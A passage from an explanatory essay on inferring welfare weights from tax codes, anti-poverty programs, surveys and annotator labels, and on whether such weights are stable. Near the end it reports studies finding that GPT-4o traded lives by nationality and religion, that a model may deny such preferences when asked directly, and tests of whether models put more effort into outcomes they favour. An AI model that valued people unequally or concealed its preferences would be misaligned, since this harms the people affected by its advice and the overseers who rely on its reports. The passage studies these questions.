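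The estimates depend on how strongly people respond to taxes. For most taxpayers, Hendren assumes that income rises by 0.3% when the share they keep of an extra dollar rises by 1%. Assuming 0.5% instead would widen the gap between the weights on rich and poor, and assuming 0.1% would narrow it. In the main estimates, no weight is more than twice any other. Lockwood and Weinzierl solved the same problem in 2016 with aggregated data from the Congressional Budget Office, and Hendren reports that his weights are consistent with theirs.

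Like the income weights in the 2023 version of Circular A-4, Hendren's weights combine the good a dollar does with the priority of the person who gets it. Under the circular's formula, a dollar for one person counts about 25 times as much as a dollar for someone with ten times the income. In Hendren's main estimates, it counts at most twice as much. If the 25 is purely a conversion factor, meaning that the poorer person's dollar does 25 times as much good, then Hendren's estimates give the poorer person's welfare at most 2/25, or 8%, of the priority of the richer person's.

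Few legislators probably hold such a view. They may think that a dollar does far less than 25 times as much good, or that people have some right to what they earn. They may also have misjudged how taxpayers respond, in which case weights based on the true response aren't the ones they had in mind. And a tax code is the product of many compromises, so perhaps nobody thinks it is the best one available. The tax returns are compatible with all these explanations.

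Hendren's main use for the weights doesn't require us to choose among them. Suppose a project would make the poor better off by \$1 and the rich worse off by \$1.50. Giving the poor the same \$1 through taxes would cost the rich \$1.77. The government could therefore carry out the project and redistribute \$1 less through taxes, which leaves the poor where they started and the rich \$0.27 ahead. This works however much anyone thinks rich and poor should count, because the weight serves as the price of redistributing through taxes. Hendren uses the same prices to adjust economic growth for inequality. Average household income in the US rose by about \$18,300 between 1979 and 2012, but spreading the gains equally through the tax system would have reduced them to about \$15,000. The prices hold only for small changes, since a large change to the tax schedule would alter the costs Hendren used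 to calculate them.

### Measuring the benefit separately

A program may give priority to one group because that group benefits more or because its welfare counts for more. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) try to separate these explanations by measuring the benefits directly. They apply their method to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty program that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about \$20.

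PROGRESA suits this purpose because administrators ranked households by a poverty score and also chose at random which villages would get the program first. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 joined in 1998 and the other 186 in 2000. Comparing the two groups lets researchers estimate how much different kinds of household gained from the program. Björkegren and colleagues looked at consumption per person, the number of days young children were sick and the number of school days older children missed.

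They then searched for the weights that best explain the ranking of 7,767 households. In their model, the value of enrolling household $i$ is

$$\omega(x_i)\Big(\alpha + \sum_j \beta_j\,\Delta v_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the household's estimated gain in outcome $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the value of that outcome. The constant $\alpha$ is the value of enrolling any household, whatever the effect on the three outcomes. The welfare weight $\omega(x_i)$ depends on the household's traits $x_i$, such as income and whether it is indigenous. The higher this value, the more likely the household is to rank above others.

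The method needs at least one trait that affects how much a household gains but gives it no claim to priority. If the welfare weight could depend on every trait that affects the gain, we could set every $\beta_j$ to zero and explain the whole ranking by welfare weights, as if the gains didn't matter. Björkegren and colleagues use fine details of a household's composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If two households have the same claim to priority but gain different amounts, their places in the ranking show how much the gain counts. Comparing two households that gain the same amount but differ in, say, income then shows how much income affects the welfare weight.

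The next table converts their estimates into relative weights, where 1 means that the trait makes no difference. The last column comes from a 2023 survey in which 429 Mexican residents made a series of choices between hypothetical households. The survey varied the terms to find the point at which they were indifferent.

| Trait | 1999 ranking, benefits ignored | 1999 ranking, benefits included | 2003 ranking, benefits included | Residents' survey (median) |
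|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 1.83 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Head finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

The ranking favoured indigenous households, but they also gained much more from the program. With equal welfare weights for everyone, they would have ranked considerably higher than they did, so their estimated weight is 0.84 times that of other households (95% confidence interval about 0.80 to 0.96). If we ignored the benefits, their weight would seem to be nearly twice that of others.

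We should be careful with that number, because its sign depends on how we measure the benefit. The main estimates use the logarithm of consumption, so a 10% rise counts equally for every household, rich or poor. The weight on indigenous households rises above 1 when Björkegren and colleagues count pesos instead, and also when they use only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking. The effects of household size, income and education are more robust.

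Choosing whether to measure gains in pesos or percentages means choosing conversion factors. Björkegren and colleagues had to decide which gains count as equal before they could report priority weights. The data from the randomised villages show how many pesos a household gained, which Hendren's tax returns do not, but they don't show how much better off those pesos made the household.

Like the 1999 weights, the survey results favour poorer and less educated households, but by much smaller amounts, and residents' answers about income varied too much to rule out no effect. For indigenous households, the direction differs between the survey and the 1999 weights. A developer who asked the public for weights would therefore favour different people from one who inferred them from the program.

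It is also unclear whose weights the ranking contains. PROGRESA's administrators first classified households as poor or not poor by income per person, then used a statistical procedure to predict that classification from traits such as housing and language. Nobody had to decide how much an indigenous family's welfare should count. The weights describe what the formula did, much as the implicit weights in pooled training describe a reward model whose developers never chose any weights. Björkegren and colleagues suggest using their method to audit a program, then changing the program if people dislike the weights it implies. A developer could audit an assistant's policies similarly, but would first need to measure how each policy affects different users and choose a common unit for the effects.

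### Choices between patients or accident victims

Surveys about life and death ask people to choose directly between two others. For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and whether they had had cancer. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the answers and used the resulting scores in an algorithm that matches donors with patients.

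These scores measure how reliably respondents choose one patient over another, which depends on how far they agree as well as on how strongly they prefer that patient, so the scores are not welfare weights. If respondents pick a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old in 90% of comparisons, the model gives the younger patient a score nine times as high. But respondents who make that choice might still save two 70-year-olds before one 30-year-old, which would mean they give the younger patient less than twice the older one's weight. To find the weight, we would have to vary the number of patients on each side until the respondents switched.

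Freedman and colleagues limited the damage that a wrong score could do. Their algorithm first finds the plans that allow the most transplants and uses the scores only to choose among them, so no score can reduce the number of people who get a kidney.

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) asked people in 233 countries and territories whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and collected about 40 million decisions. Respondents tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. The main results show how much each trait changes the chance that respondents spare someone. This is again a difference in how often they choose an option, so an increase of 10 percentage points doesn't mean that a person's welfare counts for 10% more.

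Both surveys also fail to separate the two factors of the combined weight. Someone who gives the kidney to a 30-year-old may expect that patient to gain more years of life, or may think the young should come first even when the gain is the same. A survey could separate these reasons by stating that both patients would live for ten more years. Respondents who still favoured the younger patient would be giving priority to youth, provided they thought ten years at 30 and ten years at 70 were worth the same to the person living them. Without that assumption, the conversion factor would again be unknown.

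### Learning a social welfare function

A decision-maker needn't use a weighted sum of people's welfare. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) examines whether we can learn both a decision-maker's weights and their attitude to inequality from past decisions. One of the paper's examples is closing schools during the Covid-19 pandemic, which protected medically vulnerable people but disadvantaged students and parents.

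They assume that the decision-maker ranks options by a weighted power mean. With positive utilities, weights that add up to 1 and an exponent $\rho$, this is

$$M(x) = \Big(\sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

At $\rho = 1$ the power mean is a weighted sum. As $\rho$ approaches 0 it becomes a weighted product, $\prod_i u_i(x)^{w_i}$, and as $\rho$ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the utility of the worst-off person. Each weight belongs to a particular person and stays the same however well off that person is. The exponent applies to everyone, and the lower it is, the more a gain to the worst-off person counts.

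The formula needs positive utilities, so we have to add a constant to those of Ana, Ben and Chloe. In the next table, everyone has equal weight and we add either 1 or 4 to every utility.

| Exponent | A and B after adding 1 | Winner | A and B after adding 4 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 and 1.67 | A | 5.00 and 4.67 | A |
| 0 | 1.59 and 1.59 | Tie | 4.82 and 4.64 | A |
| −1 | 1.33 and 1.50 | B | 4.67 and 4.62 | A |

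The constant doesn't affect which option has the larger sum, but at an exponent of −1 it determines which option wins. After we add 1, Ana has four times as much utility as the others under A, so her gain counts for much less than theirs. After we add 4, she has less than twice as much, and the adjustment for inequality is too small to outweigh her larger gain. People's own choices determine neither this constant nor the size of a unit.

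Assuming the utilities are known, Pardeshi and colleagues prove limits on how many decisions are needed to predict new ones. If we also know the weights, we only need to learn the exponent. As the exponent increases, the ranking of any two options can reverse only a limited number of times, so a few comparisons rule out most possible values. With $d$ people, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to $\log d$. If the weights are unknown too, it grows roughly in proportion to $d \log d$, because each additional person adds a weight to learn.

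If each recorded comparison has a chance $e$ of being wrong, the bound grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is about 1.6 when 10% are wrong and 25 when 40% are. Pardeshi and colleagues also analyse a model in which mistakes are more likely when two options are nearly equal, as in Bradley–Terry.

These results guarantee that the learned weights will accurately predict new decisions of the same kind, but not that they are the true weights. If two lists of weights predict almost the same decisions, either satisfies the guarantee, even though they might predict different decisions when the stakes are unusual.

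Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method with data from an American nonprofit that distributes donated food. Earlier research had estimated how 18 donors, volunteers, recipients and staff valued hundreds of possible destinations, based on features such as travel time and local poverty. Pardeshi and colleagues chose an exponent and random weights, simulated decisions from them, and tried to recover both from those decisions. The estimated weights approached the true ones as the number of decisions grew and the noise fell. The exponent was harder to recover from comparisons than from numerical ratings of social welfare. Because the decisions were simulated, we don't know whether a real food charity, or anyone else, follows a power mean.

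A wrong scale can also lead a researcher to attribute the wrong ethical view to someone. Suppose an official adds up welfare, believes that Ana's units are half the size of Ben's and Chloe's, and therefore chooses B. A researcher who treats everyone's units as equal, gives everyone equal weight and adds 1 to the utilities can explain this choice with an exponent of −1. The official then appears to care about inequality, when in fact the official and the researcher disagree about how much Ana gains.

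Letting the weights vary removes that particular mistake, but then we can no longer separate conversion factors from priority weights. For any exponent other than 0,

$$w_{\text{Ana}}\,u_{\text{Ana}}^{\rho} = \frac{w_{\text{Ana}}}{a^{\rho}}\,\big(a\,u_{\text{Ana}}\big)^{\rho}$$

so we can multiply Ana's utilities by $a$, divide her weight by $a^{\rho}$ and get the same ranking of every option. (Dividing all the weights by their new total, so that they add up to 1 again, doesn't affect the ranking.) At an exponent of 0, the size of her units makes no difference to the ranking, as under Nash's product rule.

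### Planners who are unsure of the weights

There is one family of rules for which a planner's decisions do separate people's scales from their weights. Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, considers a planner who has a whole set $\Lambda$ of possible weights in mind and judges each option by the weights that make it look worst:

$$W(x) = \min_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\sum_i \lambda_i\,u_i(x)$$

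The weights in each list $\lambda$ add up to 1. Economists call this rule "min-of-means". If $\Lambda$ contains a single list, the rule is a weighted sum, and if $\Lambda$ contains every possible list, the rule depends only on the worst-off person's welfare.

Suppose there are only Ana and Ben, and the planner thinks Ana's weight could be anything from 1/3 to 2/3, with the rest going to Ben. The planner uses the weights that make the weighted sum lowest, which means giving the larger weight to whoever is worse off. When Ana is worse off, her weight is 2/3, and the planner would accept a loss of up to 2 units for Ben to give her 1 unit. When she is better off, her weight is 1/3, and the planner would accept a loss of only up to half a unit. The rate at which the planner trades Ben's welfare for Ana's therefore changes abruptly when the two are equally well off.

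An outsider can use this change to find the scale. Suppose we have written Ana's utilities in units half the size of Ben's, so her numbers are twice as large as they should be. We see from the planner's decisions that the terms change when Ana's number is 8 and Ben's is 4, and again when hers is 20 and his is 10. If the terms change where the two are equally well off, then a rise of 12 on Ana's scale equals a rise of 6 on Ben's, so two of her units equal one of his. Once we halve her numbers, the terms on either side of the change give the limits of 1/3 and 2/3.

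This fails for a weighted sum, because the planner then trades Ana's gains against Ben's on the same terms everywhere, so there is no change to observe. When the rule has several lists of weights, doubling Ana's numbers would require halving her weight in every list to keep the same decisions. The weights (2/3, 1/3) would become (1/3, 1/3), which add up to 2/3, and (1/3, 2/3) would become (1/6, 2/3), which add up to 5/6. No single factor can bring both totals back to 1, so the doubled scale doesn't fit the rule. With only one list, we can always divide by the total, so every scale fits. This is why the weights in Harsanyi's theorem, which leads to a weighted sum, depend on the choice of scales.

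Mononen proves that the planner's decisions identify everyone's utilities, up to one shared unit and zero point, exactly when every way of taking utility from one person and giving it to another would change social welfare in at least some situation. (The weights are then identified too, apart from any that the planner never uses.) One example mixes average utility with the utility of the worst-off person:

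$$W(x) = \theta \times \text{average utility} + (1-\theta) \times \text{lowest utility}$$

Everything in the model, including the scales and weights, is identified when $0 \le \theta < 1$. The scales and weights are inseparable only at $\theta = 1$, which is plain utilitarianism, so Mononen calls utilitarianism a knife-edge case.

This result doesn't give us a comparison that is independent of the planner's ethics. We observe where the terms change and infer that the planner regards Ana and Ben as equally well off there. But suppose a planner knows exactly how well off they are and thinks that a newcomer like Ana is entitled to only half as much welfare as Ben. This planner's terms change when Ana has half of Ben's welfare. Our method would record the two as equally well off at that point and give Ana a conversion factor twice as large as it should be. The weights would then look impartial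 because the bias against Ana would be hidden in her conversion factor.

The theorem also requires the same variety in people's preferences that Harsanyi's theorem needs for unique weights. Even when that condition holds, a planner who is close to utilitarian would be hard to tell from a true utilitarian. With two people and $\theta = 0.9$, the worse-off person's weight is 0.55 and the other's is 0.45. To find the scales, we would have to find where the planner switches between those weights, and a few careless decisions near that point could hide it.

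## Are inferred weights stable?

A developer might infer from a judge's decisions that Ana's welfare counts twice as much as Ben's, then use that ratio for months in decisions the judge never saw. But the judge might have answered differently a week later, or if the question had mentioned losses instead of gains. People's answers about who should benefit do shift in these ways, especially when the choice is close. Language models can rank lives by nationality quite consistently when forced to choose, but GPT-4o stopped doing so when it could answer "no preference".

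### What has to stay the same

An inferred weight can be stable in four respects:

- On repetition, if the same person answers the same question again and the answers imply the same weight.
- Across wordings, if two descriptions of the same choice lead to the same weight.
- Across contexts and stakes, if a weight inferred from small sums of money, say, also predicts decisions about large sums or about pain.
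- Across groups, if different people, such as patients and surgeons, give answers that imply the same weight.

If a judge's answers vary at random around a fixed weight, their average settles as the answers accumulate, and a developer can train on that average. Weights that change with the wording of the question are harder to handle. A developer could average over many wordings, but someone would have to choose the list, and a list with more questions about losses would give a different average.

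The target also has to hold in the contexts where the assistant will use it, but it can be a rule rather than a single number. For example, a judge who follows Nash's product rule keeps the same rule while Ana's weight changes with her circumstances. Groups don't have to agree on the weights. If patients and surgeons favour different ones, a survey may have measured both correctly, and the developer has to decide whose to use.

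Suppose a judge's answers favour B in May, implying a weight of 1/2 for Ana, and favour A in June, implying a weight of 1. The judge may have held the same view both times but expressed it carelessly, in which case we should average the two answers. The judge may have had no view and formed one each time from whatever the question brought to mind. Or the judge may have learned something about Ana that gave them a good reason to change their mind, in which case we should use only the June answer.

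We can tell which of these happened by asking more questions, but not from the two numbers alone. A careless judge's answers will be inconsistent in July too. A judge who forms views on the spot will tend to give the May answer again if we restore the May wording. A judge who had a reason for the change can usually state it, and their new answer should stay the same when we reword the question.

### The same two patients on different days

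Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people recruited online which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependants, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their body weight. Six pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the positions of the patients and the order of the traits to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covers the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions.

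Three of the six pairs had an obvious answer, and participants made the same choice more than 99% of the time. The other three divided participants, who made their own more common choice 86 to 88% of the time on average, where 50% is the lowest possible figure. Someone who picks a patient 86% of the time has about a 24% chance of giving conflicting answers if asked twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

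Haste doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers. People took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. A window also asked them to confirm every choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much each participant cared about each trait. On the three divisive pairs, answers were more stable the further apart the two patients were by that participant's estimates (a correlation of 0.43).

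The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern for someone whose weights never change but whose choices are noisy. To test whether people's way of deciding had also changed, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients.

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80% |
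| Different people | 73% |
| Same fixed rule, different sessions | 89% |

The last row shows how much models disagree because each learns from only one session's answers. Boerstler and colleagues conclude from the gap between 80% and 89% that participants may change how they decide from one session to the next. But part of the gap is probably noise, because the fixed rule's answers contained no mistakes, and a person with constant weights who sometimes made mistakes would also fall below 89%. Still, it's surprising that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers.

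Random wavering can decide the result in a small group, but it matters less in a large one because it cancels out. On one of the divisive pairs, participants chose one patient 52.9% of the time. By a rough calculation, if the 52 participants had each answered only once, their wavering would have given the other patient the majority about a quarter of the time.

The participants had nothing at stake, and doctors or kidney patients might change their answers more or less often. Freedman and colleagues took their kidney scores from a single survey, and they saw the choice of respondents as one reason not to apply those scores directly to a real exchange. They wanted patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to have a say first.

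### Giving less when taking is allowed

In a dictator game, one person decides how to share money with a stranger who has no say. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), an experiment by the economist John List, showed that the gift depends heavily on which other options are available. (He is not the List who compared welfare judgments with translation.) This makes the gift a less reliable measure of the weight people give to a stranger's welfare, though it looks like an ideal one because it is their own money given up for someone else. In the experiment, both players received \$5, and the dictator received another \$5 to share or keep.

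| What the dictator could do | Gave something | Neither gave nor took | Took something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to \$5 | about 71% | about 29% | not possible |
| Give up to \$5 or take \$1 | about 35% | about 45% | about 20% |

When dictators could take all of the stranger's \$5, only about 10% gave anything and more than 40% took everything.

A fixed weight on the stranger's money can't explain the table. A dictator who gives \$2 in the first version prefers that to keeping everything. If their weight is fixed, the option to take \$1 may lead them to take instead of give, but it shouldn't lead them to neither give nor take. The share who did neither should therefore have stayed the same or fallen, but it rose from 29% to 45%. Different people played each version, but chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain so large a change.

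Perhaps dictators don't want to look selfish. Keeping everything is the meanest option in the first version but seems almost decent in the second. Such a dictator may care about the same things in both versions, but the size of the gift then reflects concern for appearances as well as for the stranger. A weight that a developer inferred from either version would depend on the list of options, as zero–one scaling does.

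List also ran a version in which both players had earned their money. About two thirds of the dictators then neither gave nor took anything. This shift is easier to defend, since many people think someone who worked for \$5 has a better claim to it than someone who was handed it. An assistant that learned from these people should probably treat earned and unearned money differently too.

Economists have also measured the same people's generosity years apart, with mixed results. Chuang and Schechter (2015) reviewed such work and added data from rural Paraguay, where they found that answers to survey questions about social preferences were quite stable but behaviour in experimental games was not. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam (2014) measured the same people's contributions to public goods, including a bridge, over six years in rural Vietnam and concluded that social preferences are stable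 over long periods.

The Vietnamese evidence is a correlation between people's contributions at two different times, which shows that relatively generous people tend to stay relatively generous. It doesn't show that the weight they give to others' welfare is stable, because the correlation would be perfect even if everyone came to care half as much about their neighbours and halved their contributions.

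### Weights that change with the tax code

Weights inferred from a tax schedule depend on the year and on how strongly we think people respond to taxes. We can see how much with a standard formula for the top tax bracket. The cost to the government of making top earners \$1 better off, which the inverse-optimum method treats as the weight on their dollar, is

$$g_{\text{top}} = 1 - e\,a\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

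Here $t$ is the top tax rate, and $e$ is the percentage by which top earners' incomes rise when the share they keep of an extra dollar rises by 1%. The number $a$ describes how incomes are spread above the top bracket's threshold, and 1.5 is a reasonable value for the United States.

The top federal income tax rate was 50% in 1986 and 28% in 1988. The next table compares the implied weights on a poor person's dollar and a top earner's dollar. It uses Hendren's 2012 estimate of 1.15 for the poor in both years and ignores state taxes, so it shows how sensitive the method is but doesn't give a serious estimate for either year.

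| Assumed response ($e$) | Relative weight on the poor, 1986 | Relative weight on the poor, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 2.09 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 4.60 | 1.62 |

If the response is 0.3, the inferred relative weight on the poor falls by a third in two years. It's hard to believe that Congress's concern for the poor fell that much so quickly. The reform that cut the rate also removed many deductions, so the new schedule was less generous to top earners than the rate cut alone would have been. Legislators with unchanged weights would also have picked 28% if they had come to believe that the response was about 0.77 instead of 0.3, and we can't tell from the tax code what they believed.

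Lockwood and Weinzierl ran a full version of this calculation on US tax policy from 1979 to 2010 and concluded that the results either undermine the ethical relevance of such inferred weights or challenge assumptions that economists routinely make. The weights behind PROGRESA, the Mexican anti-poverty program, also changed over time. With benefits included, the weight on indigenous households was below that on others in 1999 and slightly above it in 2003. A developer choosing which year's weights to train an assistant on would therefore also be choosing whether to give indigenous households priority.

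### Do annotators have preferences to measure?

The same doubts apply to the labels that developers collect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether a label expresses a preference before they worry about how to combine labels. They distinguish four things a label may be:

- A non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no view and responds because the task requires it.
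- A constructed preference, which the annotator puts together on the spot and which may change with the context.
- A measurement artifact, such as a rating by someone who misread the response.
- A genuine preference.

Political scientists have known about non-attitudes since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question again later. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators often have real preferences when one response is clearly better, but expect more trouble with questions about values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

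Four proposed tests check whether an annotator answers consistently. A developer can repeat a question on another day, reword it, change the order of the responses, or ask several questions about the same value. None of these tests can detect that annotators define a word differently from one another. If Ana always reads "helpful" as "informative" and Ben always reads it as "comforting", both will pass, and their disagreement will look like a difference in preferences.

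Ghafouri and colleagues applied the tests for repetition and wording to two existing datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. They counted how often the same annotator rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to one request for a way to disable a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that used different technical terms.

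For 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM, the annotator had rated exactly the same prompt and response more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of these as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and 2% as genuine but unsettled preferences. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent cases, not to labels in general. The classification relies partly on judgments about which content could support a preference. People probably don't have deep convictions about "Hi there!", but harder cases leave more room for dispute.

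PluriHarms tested wording with only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Annotators' inconsistency may skew the results instead of averaging out. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They see this as evidence that unstable labels bias the result towards leniency.

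At least part of the difference has a less worrying explanation. Strict annotators who rate nearly everything above 90 have little room to be inconsistent, so they will look more consistent than lenient ones even if their views are no firmer. A filter that drops inconsistent annotators would then remove people for being lenient.

Dropping an annotator sets that person's welfare weight to 0. That seems right if the person answered at random. But if Ben wavers because he finds both responses acceptable, he has a view, and removing him gives more influence to people who feel strongly. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the trained model. They found that age, politics and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't just recruit steadier groups.

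Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model, such as one that gives each annotator a separate level of noise, would not handle all this, because random answers and answers that depend on the wording require different treatment. We can reduce the influence of random answers, but if people respond to the wording, we have to improve the question or decide which wording to trust. Their argument is convincing for the reactor prompts, where no amount of repeating the same wording would have exposed the problem.

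Even a sound label can go out of date. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that preferences drift during and after labelling, which is a problem when a developer collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly. The problem is worst when an annotator has a reasoned change of mind, because the old label stays in the data with nothing to mark it as a view they have given up.

### Exchange rates between lives in language models

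Models increasingly label data in place of people, so it matters whether a trained language model applies stable weights of its own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this by asking models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders. They then assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A model's chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ then depends on the gap between the two means, $d$, measured against their combined noise, $s$:

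$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

Here $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative normal distribution. This works much like the Bradley–Terry model, except that some outcomes can be noisier than others.

To compare lives, they varied the number $N$ of people saved in each country $X$ and fitted a curve to the estimated utilities:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

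An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. If the curves for $X$ and $Y$ have the same slope $a$, one life in $Y$ is worth

$$e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a}$$

lives in $X$. If the slopes differ, the rate also depends on how many lives are at stake. For GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues report that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. In a separate test, about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist life.

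These rates are sensitive to small errors because the utilities appear in an exponent. In an invented example where the slope is 0.5 and the utility gap between two countries is 1.15, the exchange rate is about 10. If the true gap is 1.0, the rate is 7.4, and if it is 1.3, the rate is 13.5. With both variances equal to 1, a gap of 1.15 means that the model chooses one life in the favoured country over one in the other about 79% of the time. A moderate preference for one country can therefore produce a large exchange rate.

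Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the models' utilities changed when the questions were presented differently. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed questions in the middle of long software logs. The utilities from different versions were highly correlated. But a correlation across many outcomes can stay high even if two similar outcomes swap ranks, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular exchange rate is accurate.

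The questions in these tests also had no neutral answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. When a four-point scale forced it to favour one side, GPT-4o ranked some countries above others. When a five-point scale offered "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison.

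This result has two plausible interpretations. GPT-4o may be indifferent between nationalities and break ties consistently when forced to choose. Or training may have taught it to give the neutral answer whenever one is available, while the ranking still affects other decisions. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated the second interpretation, noting that a model may deny such a preference if asked outright.

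Comparing unequal numbers of lives would help distinguish these readings. A model that only breaks ties would save nine people in any country over one person in any other, while a model with an exchange rate of ten would sometimes save the one. Since Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives, tie-breaking alone shouldn't produce a rate as high as ten if their curves are accurate. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and didn't estimate exchange rates, so their experiment can't show how large the rates would be with a neutral option.

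The format of a question affected other models too. Khan and colleagues gave five of them an opinion survey and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation of countries' average answers. In a simulated hiring task, asking the models to explain their reasoning first also changed several of their preferences.

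The closest replication on models from 2026 is *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), which repeated the forced choices with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, but not the most capable models available. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices about lives in different countries predicted its other choices with 93% accuracy on average, so the consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found also appears in newer models. However, some of that accuracy may come from easy questions, because a model that chose based only on the number of lives would also be very predictable.

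Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these preferences affect what models do. They set writing tasks, such as essays and grant proposals, and told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its text won a competition. Other models judged the texts without knowing which outcome was on offer. Texts written for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2% of the time against texts written for an outcome it ranked low, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, its texts won 76.8% of the time against texts written from the same prompt without the urging, so the judges could detect better work.

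Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence of goals that motivate a model. This eases the concern that models secretly work harder for some nationalities than others, but a biased weight can do harm even if it doesn't motivate the model. An assistant that helps a charity choose between two countries has to rank outcomes, much as models did when answering the original questions. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' advice about donations did match their measured preferences.

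A further problem is that models standing in for people can give inconsistent answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested models' estimates of how much a person would pay for something. If a model estimates that Ana would pay \$30 for one item and \$10 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay \$20 to exchange the second for the first. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. A developer who used such estimates to set Ana's weight could get different results depending on how the model was asked, even if Ana's own preferences were consistent.

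### Can a model's weights reveal the annotators' weights?

We can't simply read annotators' weights from the finished model. Even if GPT-4o really traded ten American lives for one Japanese life, that wouldn't show that its annotators would too, because annotators compare responses to prompts and rarely choose between lives in two countries. The model's ranking of nationalities could come from the text it learned from before any feedback, from the developer's instructions, or from the way training extended judgments about other subjects.

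Mazeika and colleagues found that as models from different developers became more capable, their utilities became more alike. They suspect that overlapping training text caused this. If they are right, the rankings reveal little about any particular group of annotators. However, developers also give their annotators similar instructions, which could also make the models' utilities more alike.

We could settle more of this by training two copies of a model that hasn't had human feedback on labels from groups with different known weights, and asking both copies to choose between people before and after training. If their choices diverged, each toward its own group's weights, the labels would have conveyed those weights. We would need to ask in several formats, with and without a neutral option, because a difference that appeared in only one format might disappear when users phrased their requests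 differently.

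## Can an AI system be trained without weights?

Developers can train a system without writing down a weight for anyone. They can choose responses by a kind of vote, let a randomly drawn person decide, or give each user a separate model. None of these methods requires judging whether Ana gains more than Ben loses, which is useful when inferred weights change with the day and the wording of the question. But if one policy has to serve everybody, and nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off, that policy always maximises the weighted sum of people's welfare for some set of weights.

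### Nash learning from human feedback

Pooled training gives each response a single score, which reflects its average win rate against the alternatives. Nash learning from human feedback skips the score and works with the results for each pair of responses:

1. For each pair, estimate the share of people who would pick $y$ over $z$, and subtract the share who would pick $z$ over $y$. This is the margin, $M(y,z)$.
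2. Imagine a game in which two players each choose a policy. Each policy produces a response, and a randomly drawn person picks the one they prefer. The expected margin is one player's gain and the other's loss.
3. Choose the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;z\sim\pi'}\big[M(y,z)\big]$$

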